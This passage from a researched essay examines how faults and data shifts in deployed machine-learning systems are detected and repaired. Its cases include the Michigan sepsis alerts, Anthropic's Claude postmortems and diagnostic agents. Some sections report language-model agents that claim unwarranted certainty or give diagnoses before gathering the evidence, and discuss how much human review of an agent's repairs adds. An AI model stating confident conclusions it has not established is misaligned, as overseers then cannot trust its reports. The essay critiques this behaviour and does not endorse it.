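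There is little evidence that the automated stages work well. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach or a tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine reported an evaluation in live production. "Automated" in the table therefore means only that software performs the task, whether or not it does so reliably. Fifteen sources reported problems with badly set thresholds and poor alerts, although 19 offered some remedy for them.

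Finding the root cause was the most frequently reported challenge (31 sources), followed by gaps in skills and unclear responsibilities (30). No source monitored all five layers of a system, from data preparation to business results, and only eight covered four. An engineer who traces a fault from one layer to the next may therefore be making up for tools that nobody has connected. Searching within subgroups was also less common than other kinds of detection, so the methods best suited to localized shifts were not widely used.

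These figures count publications, not companies, and a problem may appear in many sources because it is fashionable to mention. Still, the focus groups and the reviews agree on where people spend their effort. They are much weaker evidence about whether people will have to keep doing this work. In a survey cited by Leest and colleagues, 77% of respondents had either no monitoring tools or only ones they had built themselves, so people may be doing the work partly because they lack tools, which is weak evidence that it requires a person.

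### The sepsis alerts at Michigan

At the University of Michigan's hospital, nurses were the first to notice the sepsis model's extra alerts. The hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission.

A simple program could probably have detected the change at least as early. Wong and colleagues published weekly figures for 24 hospitals, counted from the week of each health system's first Covid-19 case. In the eight weeks before that case and the week of the case itself, between 9% and 10% of patients set off an alert on an average day. The share then rose to 11%, 15% and 21% in the next three weeks. An alarm set at 12% would have gone off about a week before Michigan's pause, without any data on who had sepsis. That threshold is easy to choose in hindsight, and Michigan's own figures may have differed from the average, but software is better at counting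 alerts than busy ward staff are.

It is less clear who found the cause. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* attributes the surge to the pandemic but, as the first section explained, neither publication tests its account of how the pandemic caused it. The two publications are also not fully independent, because Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan is an author of both.

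The hospital's committee for clinical AI, which one of the letter's authors chaired, decided to switch the model off. It could reasonably do this without establishing the cause. Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short of time, and that many hospitals' procedures for responding assume a bacterial infection. The nurses provided evidence about the burden of the alerts, which no test of the inputs would have measured, and the committee had the authority to act on it. The letter recommends that such committees make reporting easy and tell clinicians what happened to their reports, presumably because people who hear nothing back stop reporting.

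### Three faults at once

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, began to complain that its answers had become worse. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the complaints to three faults in the software that runs the model. These faults did not change what users asked, so a detector that compared requests from July and August would not have caught them.

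The first problem was a routing error. From 5 August, it sent 0.8% of requests for one version of the model, Sonnet 4, to servers configured for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of those requests. A misconfiguration on 25 August occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Around the same time, a change to the code that picks the next word exposed a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most likely word.

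Users noticed within days that something was wrong, but Anthropic found their early reports hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

The routing error would have been hard to catch in any case, because correctly routed requests diluted its effect on the average. Suppose Claude normally handles 80% of test questions well, but only 60% of those that are misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average falls by 0.16 percentage points, and a team would have to grade nearly a million answers from before the fault and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If 16% of requests are misrouted, about 2,600 answers from each period would be enough.

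Individual users could see much stronger evidence of the problem than the average showed. Once the system had sent a request to the wrong server, it tended to send that person's follow-up messages there too, so some users saw one bad answer after another while others saw nothing unusual. Each affected user was observing the right subgroup without knowing it. The company also had the information to define that subgroup. Counting the short requests that reached the long-text servers would have exposed the error, but nobody had thought to monitor that number.

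Engineers found the causes, but with difficulty, because each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and together they looked like random decline. Olson and colleagues expected algorithms to struggle with several localized shifts at once, and the engineers had similar trouble with several localized faults. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change made that day. A program that listed recent changes beside the number of complaints would have put that change near the top. This kind of link was also missing in the focus groups. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read, so specific examples from users helped them. The compiler bug also came and went depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

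The engineers did not always wait for a full diagnosis before acting. They could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. They also added an automatic test for unexpected characters, so software should catch that fault next time.

### A repeat in 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had a similar problem in the spring of 2026, again because the company had changed its own product and not because the inputs had shifted. On 4 March the company lowered the assistant's default amount of reasoning because some users faced very long waits. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that internal tests had found only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users soon complained that the assistant seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. The tests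 had detected a difference this time, but the company had misjudged how much users would mind, and measuring the same tasks more precisely might not have corrected that.

The other two changes were a faulty update on 26 March to how the program stored earlier work and an instruction on 16 April to write less, which made its code worse. According to Anthropic, the three changes affected different parts of the traffic on different schedules, and neither its employees' use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first. InfoQ (2026) reports that this was partly because employees were using different versions of the program from the public, the storage bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% fall in quality.

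The employees were skilled and motivated observers, but they were watching a different product. Users outside the company had the relevant experience. One of them, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 files of recorded sessions, containing 234,760 tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a command), and found that the assistant had moved from studying code before changing it towards editing straight away. The company's account does not confirm every claim in Laurenzo's audit, but the symptoms match closely. Software must have counted the tool calls, since there were too many to read by eye, but Laurenzo suspected a change, decided which behaviour to count and had the necessary records.

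### A shift that software noticed

*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a case at Clalit Health Services, a large Israeli health organization, in which monitoring software detected a shift in a model's inputs before people did. The model predicts which chronically ill patients are likely to need hospital care, and its score determines how often a nurse follows up with each patient, from every six months to every two years. The shift, detected in mid-2023, was in patients' latest results for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme measured in blood tests.

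Researchers reran the model at three-month intervals from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the altered values, to judge whether the shift mattered. They write that a similar change in a more important feature could have affected the final score, which implies that this one had little effect. People chose to run this check, but it is a calculation that Clalit could repeat automatically for any feature it knows how to correct.

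A nurse would probably not notice this shift. It slightly changes the order of patients on a list, with months between visits, so it doesn't interrupt anyone's work. The sepsis model's alerts brought nurses to patients' bedsides, and Claude's users read its answers line by line. Who notices a shift first may depend more on how often people see a model's output, and whether they can recognize a bad one, than on the size of the shift.

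### Shifts that nobody reports

Organizations can write case reports only about problems that someone noticed, and they usually do so when a problem has become public or embarrassing. This may make people seem better at noticing problems than they are. Suppose 100 faults occur. Users report the 20 that annoy them, software catches 10 of the others, and nobody finds the remaining 70. People would then account for two-thirds of the known cases, although they caught only a fifth of the faults. Case reports can also understate how much software catches, since organizations rarely publish anything about a detector that catches a broken table without incident.

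The filter that excluded a quarter of one company's data went unnoticed for a few months. A smaller loss might never have been noticed, and the missing cases might be of this kind. Interviews can't recover them either, because participants can describe only incidents they know about.

A direct way to fill the gap would be to plant faults and record who notices them. Naveed and colleagues recommend this for testing tools that search for root causes, using faults that range from corrupted data to failures in several layers at once. They also suggest sampling cases that set off no alarm to estimate how many problems a monitor misses. A hospital could hardly plant faults in a model guiding treatment, so it would have to use a copy of the system. But a copy sends no alerts to the wards, so the test would leave out the nurses, who were the first to complain at Michigan.

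## Can diagnosis and repair be done without a person?

Software can now do much of the diagnosis and repair. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are language models that query data and run code on their own, on 90 faults in computer systems. The best agent named the faulty component at the first attempt in 88.9% of cases, at about 26 cents per case. Other agents retrain a deployed model and keep the new version only if it does better on test data. But Bi and colleagues included only faults that had left evidence in the records, and most tests of automatic repair have used damage that researchers caused deliberately. People still supply facts that nobody recorded, and they must decide which errors are tolerable and who may change the model.

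### Matching the repair to the cause

Shifts in a hospital have very different causes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* lists new kinds of patient, new clinical practices, new equipment, new diseases and changes in how staff collect data. The table gives a suitable repair for some common causes, and the likely result if a team simply retrains the model on its latest data.

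| Cause | Repair that fits | Result of retraining on the latest data |
|---|---|---|
| A failed table join writes zeros | Mend the join and refill the affected records | The model learns from false zeros, and may get worse once someone mends the join |
| A disease becomes more common but looks the same | Recalibrate the model's outputs | Usually works, but needs more labelled cases |
| A new scanner changes the images | Adjust the images, or retrain with images from the new scanner | Works if enough of the new images have labels |
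| Customers change their behaviour for good | Retrain on cases from after the change | Works once enough outcomes have arrived |
| A two-week event changes their behaviour | Wait, or use a model stored from a similar event | The model learns a pattern that is about to disappear |
| A faulty sensor scrambles the labels | Discard the batch and collect the labels again | The model learns noise |

If nobody knows a repair that works, the team can restrict the model or withdraw it, as Michigan did with its sepsis alerts.

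### How automatic retraining goes wrong

Many systems retrain the model whenever a detector raises an alarm, whatever the cause. Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Healing Machine Learning*, illustrate the danger with an invented case. A sensor malfunctions, and 80% of the labels in one batch no longer have any connection with the inputs. Suppose that half of these scrambled labels are positive. A model retrained on that batch alone would learn

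learned risk = 0.2 × true risk + 0.8 × 0.5

A patient whose true risk is 90% would get a score of 58%, and one whose true risk is 10% would get 42%. If the hospital sends alerts at 70%, they would stop, because no score could exceed 60%. The old model would have kept working, since the inputs and the real outcomes had not changed. The new model would still give wrong scores after the next batch of data, even though that data would be sound.

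Retraining can fail even when every record is correct. In the focus groups for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, a member of the team with the most advanced monitoring said that their retrained models often adapted to the effects of a temporary event in the training data, then performed worse once those effects disappeared.

Late labels make this mistake more likely. Suppose an online shop holds a two-week sale and learns after 30 days whether each customer has left. The first outcomes from the sale arrive 16 days after it has ended. A system that retrains as soon as they arrive will fit the model to a sale that is already over. The shop could wait longer before retraining, but then it would respond more slowly to lasting changes. Data from the first days of an event can't show how long it will last, but the end date of a planned event can be looked up in a calendar.

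### Retraining at seven Toronto hospitals

Retraining without a diagnosis sometimes works. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tried it with the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicts each day whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. The detector used maximum mean discrepancy to compare the model's outputs for recent patients with its outputs for earlier ones, so it could raise an alarm before anyone knew the outcomes, although the retraining that followed required them.

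The researchers replayed the period from March 2019 to August 2020 as though the model were in use. Retraining after an alarm worked better than retraining at fixed intervals, and better than leaving the model unchanged during the Covid-19 pandemic. Of the many settings they tried, the best used the previous 60 days of data. Training for longer made the model overfit the recent patients and forget what it had learned from earlier ones.

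It is unclear how much retraining helped. The paper gives the gain in AUC over the unchanged model as 0.44, or 44 percentage points. AUC can't exceed 100, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 56, barely better than guessing. But the paper also reports that the model scored between 75 and 87 in various disease groups. The 0.44 figure may be a misprint, and the finding that retraining helped is more credible than the reported size of the gain.

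This case probably favoured automatic retraining because hospitals record deaths reliably, so the labels were sound, and the pandemic lasted long enough for the new pattern to remain useful.

Other results from Toronto show that the right repair can be hard to guess. Fine-tuning a model on more and more patients from community hospitals made it steadily worse at academic hospitals. Tuning the model to the type of hospital helped at six of the seven sites, but at the seventh, the best model was trained without data from one particular other hospital. Knowledge of the hospitals could also mislead. Two of them had switched to a more sensitive troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, but the detector found no resulting shift. At another hospital, changes in how often doctors ordered two other blood tests did cause shifts, and the model's performance fell in several groups of patients.

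An automatic search can find such exceptions by trying every option, without having to explain them, as long as there are enough labelled patients to tell the options apart. But Subasri and colleagues worked with past records, whereas a model in use can change the outcomes it later learns from.

### Self-healing machine learning

Rauba and colleagues wanted software to look for the cause before it chose a repair. They call this self-healing machine learning and divide it into four stages:

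1. Monitoring produces a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that the model has got worse.
2. Diagnosis assigns a probability to each possible cause.
3. Adaptation uses these probabilities to propose repairs.
4. Testing measures how well the model works after each repair, and the system adopts the best one.

In one example, a model that predicts diabetes gets worse. The diagnosis is 95% faulty data, 3% concept drift and 2% overfitting. The system tries removing impossible values, such as ages over 200, and separately tries adding combinations of features. It then adopts whichever version makes fewer errors on new patients.

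The researchers measure how certain a diagnosis is by its entropy. If ζ(z) is the probability of cause z, then

H = −(sum over all causes z of ζ(z) × log ζ(z))

H is zero when one cause has all the probability, and highest when all causes are equally likely. The diabetes diagnosis has an H of 0.23, compared with 1.10 for three equally likely causes.

They also prove that the best diagnosis has an H of zero, assuming the system picks one cause according to the probabilities and then acts as if it were certain. The expected error is then a weighted average of the errors from acting on each cause, which can't be lower than the smallest of those errors. However, a system that is certain of the wrong cause also has an H of zero, and the proof defines the best diagnosis as the one that leads to the best repairs, which need not be the true cause.

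Rauba and colleagues built such a system with GPT-4, a language model from 2023. After an alarm, GPT-4 received summary statistics for each feature before and after the shift, along with the monitored model's performance in different ranges of each feature. The prompt also had a space for any known context, such as an outside event. The researchers expected that later systems might gather this context themselves. The prompt templates had no place for pipeline logs.

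The templates also included the instruction "Avoid being uncertain", which is odd for a diagnostic task. In one published example with little evidence for any cause, GPT-4 responded that it was "extremely confident" that each of the eight features had shifted in a way that might have harmed the model. One of them was age, whose average had moved from 49.7 to 49.9 years. When the system then prompted it for probabilities, GPT-4 gave a much more sensible answer, assigning each feature 12.5%.

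In another example, GPT-4 gave data-entry errors the highest possible confidence as an explanation because some insulin values were negative, which is impossible in a real patient. But the researchers had simulated the patients, drawing insulin values from a normal distribution with a mean of 85 and a standard deviation of 45. GPT-4's medical knowledge was correct, but the negative values did not explain the change because about 3% of values were negative before the shift too.

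The main experiment used the same kind of simulated patients. The researchers changed how the features affected diabetes and at the same time corrupted some values by multiplying them by a constant. The table shows the model's accuracy afterwards.

| Corrupted values | Unchanged model | New model trained after the shift | Self-healing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of values in 3 features | 43% | 77% | 95% |
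| 5% of values in 2 features | 44% | 70% | 93% |
| 5% of values in all 8 features | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| 20% of values in 3 features | 46% | 61% | 70% |
| 50% of values in 3 features | 49% | 51% | 52% |

Self-healing did much better than ordinary retraining until the corruption became severe. In every case, the best repair was to remove the corrupted data and retrain on the rest. The competing methods had no step for removing bad values, and a simple filter for extreme values might have closed much of the gap. The experiment is therefore better evidence for cleaning data before retraining than for diagnosis by a language model. On five public data sets with planted corruption, self-healing beat the best alternative by 2 to 23 percentage points.

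The researchers also removed one stage at a time. Accuracy was 76% with the full system, 62% without testing, and 52% without diagnosis, the same as with no self-healing. Testing makes false alarms less harmful because the system keeps the current model unless a repair performs better.

However, the test uses labelled data collected between the start of the shift and the alarm, and it assumes that the shift was sudden and will last. During a two-week sale, a model fitted to data from the sale would do best on the test and then fail when the sale ended. Scrambled labels would spoil the test as well as the training. If 80% of the labels were random, a true difference of 20 percentage points between two models would appear as only 4.

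GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its diagnoses are weak evidence of what a current model could do. Using a better language model wouldn't fix a test that relies on bad labels, though the model might notice that the labels were bad.

### Agents that trace faults

Bi and colleagues recently tested an agent on a related task involving microservices, the small programs that together run a website or an app. When one fails, errors spread to others, and an engineer has to work out where the trouble began. In each of the 90 cases, the agent received the time of the incident, a list of components, and records such as error logs and request counts. A random choice would be right about 5% of the time, and the best statistical method was right in 38.9% of cases.

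Five published agents that follow procedures fixed by their designers averaged 16% to 53% on three mid-priced language models. Simple set-ups that left the investigation to the language model averaged 65% to 77%. GPT-6.1 Sol, working through OpenAI's programming agent Codex, scored highest at 88.9% and took under five minutes per case. The researchers could not afford to test Anthropic's Fable and Opus models, so the best available agents may do better.

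One case shows why fixed procedures did worse. In an online shop, a fault cut off the program that tracks stock. The shopping cart produced errors because it could not reach the stock program, which produced none because it received no requests. A published agent followed a procedure that did not include checking the logs, and wrongly identified the cart as the cause. The best statistical method looked for measurements that had risen, so it ranked the stock program's falling request count second to last among 373 measurements. The agents that chose their own steps found a line in the logs showing that the cart's connection to the stock program had been refused, and they identified the right program.

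This is more like searching for a failed table join than for a competitor's sale, because faults in a company's own systems usually leave records. But Bi and colleagues excluded 56 of the 542 cases they screened for the benchmark because neither a language model nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault. Those cases are more like a shift whose cause nobody recorded. The agents also only had to name the faulty component, while an engineer needs to know what went wrong inside it to repair it.

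An agent's diagnosis depends heavily on the evidence it can read. In *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), language models had to find the causes of cloud failures from written incident reports, with little other evidence. They often left out technical details and invented plausible causes. In one case, users could not upload files because someone had changed a setting in the software that distributes traffic between servers. The model correctly identified uploads as the problem but attributed the failure to a generic fault in a "backend service, API, or database". An engineer with only the report might also have had to guess.

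Agents also reach correct answers without establishing them properly. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examined 5,000 runs and found that agents often located the fault but did not fully explain how it had spread. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) found that in about 30% of cases GPT-5, now an old model, gave the right diagnosis before it had collected all the evidence needed to support it. A lucky guess does no harm if someone tests the repair before using it, but it is a poor basis for a repair that is hard to undo.

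Experience with a particular system helps an agent diagnose its faults. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) describes OpsHarness, which turns past incidents into written advice for an agent. One piece of advice is that the number of database sessions rises and falls with ordinary load, so it should not be the only basis for a diagnosis. With GPT-5.5, the average score rose from 51.2% for plain Codex to 66.0% for OpsHarness. Three of the six test sets had only 18 cases each, so the exact gain is uncertain, but accuracy also rose with the three other language models tested.

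In ordinary use, users tell OpsHarness the true cause of each past incident. People therefore still supply knowledge, but only after the incident, and the agent can reuse it. OpsHarness's scores can't be compared with those of Bi and colleagues, because it often had to name the type of fault and when it started, as well as the component.

### Agents that repair models

Agents that do the whole job, from alarm to repaired model, are newer and supported by less evidence. In October 2025, Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues reviewed 45 agents in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* and found that most neglected deployment and monitoring. Several systems published in 2026 address that gap.

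*Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes an agent that starts with a deployed model's logged mistakes. It groups them, decides whether retraining could fix each group or the cause is external, and tests the live model on new examples to check that the weakness is real. It retrains the model only after this check. In the paper's comparison, a system that retrained on all the data without sorting it got much worse as soon as the data became noisy. This agrees with Rauba and colleagues' argument that a system should look for the cause first.

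*EvalRx* (2026) emphasizes the final test more. Its agent proposes an explanation for a model's failures, checks the explanation statistically and tries a targeted repair. The repaired model replaces the old one only if it does better on data the agent did not use to make the repair. Otherwise the old model stays and the agent tries again.

A third system is really a demonstration. *Trustworthy Self-Composable Big-Data-as-a-Service* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Lamichhane, 2026) describes a team of agents that prepares data, trains a model, deploys it and monitors it for drift, with one point for human approval. The system detected a planted covariate shift at once and raised no false alarms. But the researchers generated all the data themselves, and they gave their system credit for completing stages that the competing systems were not designed to perform. Its average F1 score was 0.662, only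 slightly better than the 0.652 of a single agent.

None of these tests resembles the streaming service's problem of telling a failed join from a real loss of interest. Researchers could test this by giving an agent a model's data along with dated logs, support tickets and news, in cases that include both pipeline faults and real events. Removing one source at a time would show which ones the agent needed. An agent that identified the fault could use the method in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* to estimate how much each repair would help before making any. So far, few published studies have measured agents doing this with real shifts in live systems.

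### What remains for people

An agent that can read a company's logs, tickets and calendars and a news feed still lacks what people know but haven't written down, such as a competitor's private offer that one customer mentioned on the phone. The agent can ask, as TRCKD did when it checked its guesses with a simulated user. Someone then spends a minute answering instead of two weeks investigating. But this works only if the agent finds the right person and that person remembers the call.

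Asking for missing facts doesn't help a system decide which errors to accept, because that decision is a value judgment. Suppose that retraining raises a model's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for 98% of patients and lowers it by 20 points for the other 2%. Average accuracy rises by about 1.1 points, so a system that judges repairs by average accuracy will adopt this one. A hospital could add a rule that no subgroup may lose more than 5 points, and software could enforce it wherever a subgroup has enough patients to test. The hospital would still have to choose the limit and the subgroups, and justify those choices to patients in a subgroup that loses 4 points. SHIFT's targeted updates reduce the conflict between patients who gain and patients who lose by changing predictions only where the shift did harm, but they don't always remove it.

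Permission to make a repair is partly a separate matter, since an organization can grant it in advance. A company might let software undo any change made in the past day, because engineers can easily restore the change if the software was wrong. It might require a manager's approval to retrain the model and a committee's to withdraw it. The right level of approval depends more on how much harm a mistaken repair could do before anyone noticed, and on whether the team could reverse it, than on whether a person would have chosen better.

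The remaining job is to check the agent's work, and a person may add less to this than expected. A reviewer helps to the extent that they catch bad repairs the agent approves. Suppose an agent approves 10% of bad repairs and a reviewer working alone would approve 30%. If their mistakes are independent, 3% of bad repairs get through. If the reviewer approves every bad repair the agent approves, the figure stays at 10%. *Pioneer Agent* can take its corrected answers from a human reviewer or from another language model. If the second model shares a mistake with the one under repair, retraining will reinforce it.

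A person who only reads the agent's explanation is not very independent of the agent either. When biased models made hospital clinicians less accurate, explanations recovered little of the lost accuracy, and an invented cause can sound as convincing as a real one. A reviewer does better with evidence that the agent did not produce, such as outcomes from another source or a rerun of the old code on this week's raw data. Software can also perform many of these checks if a different team sets them up. People are most useful when they have seen something for themselves, as a nurse has after examining a patient.

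### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers must design these systems so that people can override their outputs and stop them, and must monitor how they perform after sale. A hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the hospital has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or rights, it must inform the manufacturer and the authorities and suspend its use. The Act allows a system to keep learning, and changes that the manufacturer specified in advance, as part of the original assessment, don't require a new assessment.

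As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so a hospital planning for these duties needs to check the current timetable.

American rules also focus on approval in advance. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reports that the Food and Drug Administration had listed 1,016 medical devices that use AI by March 2025. A manufacturer usually needs a new authorization for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers submit a plan for future changes along with the device, then make those changes without applying again. The agency's final guidance, issued in December 2024,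 covers both automatic updates and updates that people make. The plan must describe the changes, their risks and how the manufacturer will test them. Manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed, generally within 30 days.

An agent could therefore retrain an American medical device without supervision if the manufacturer had planned for that and the agency had agreed. If the agent found an unforeseen cause and the repair fell outside the plan, the manufacturer might have to apply for a new authorization before using the repair. Meanwhile, the hospital would have to decide whether to keep using the faulty model.
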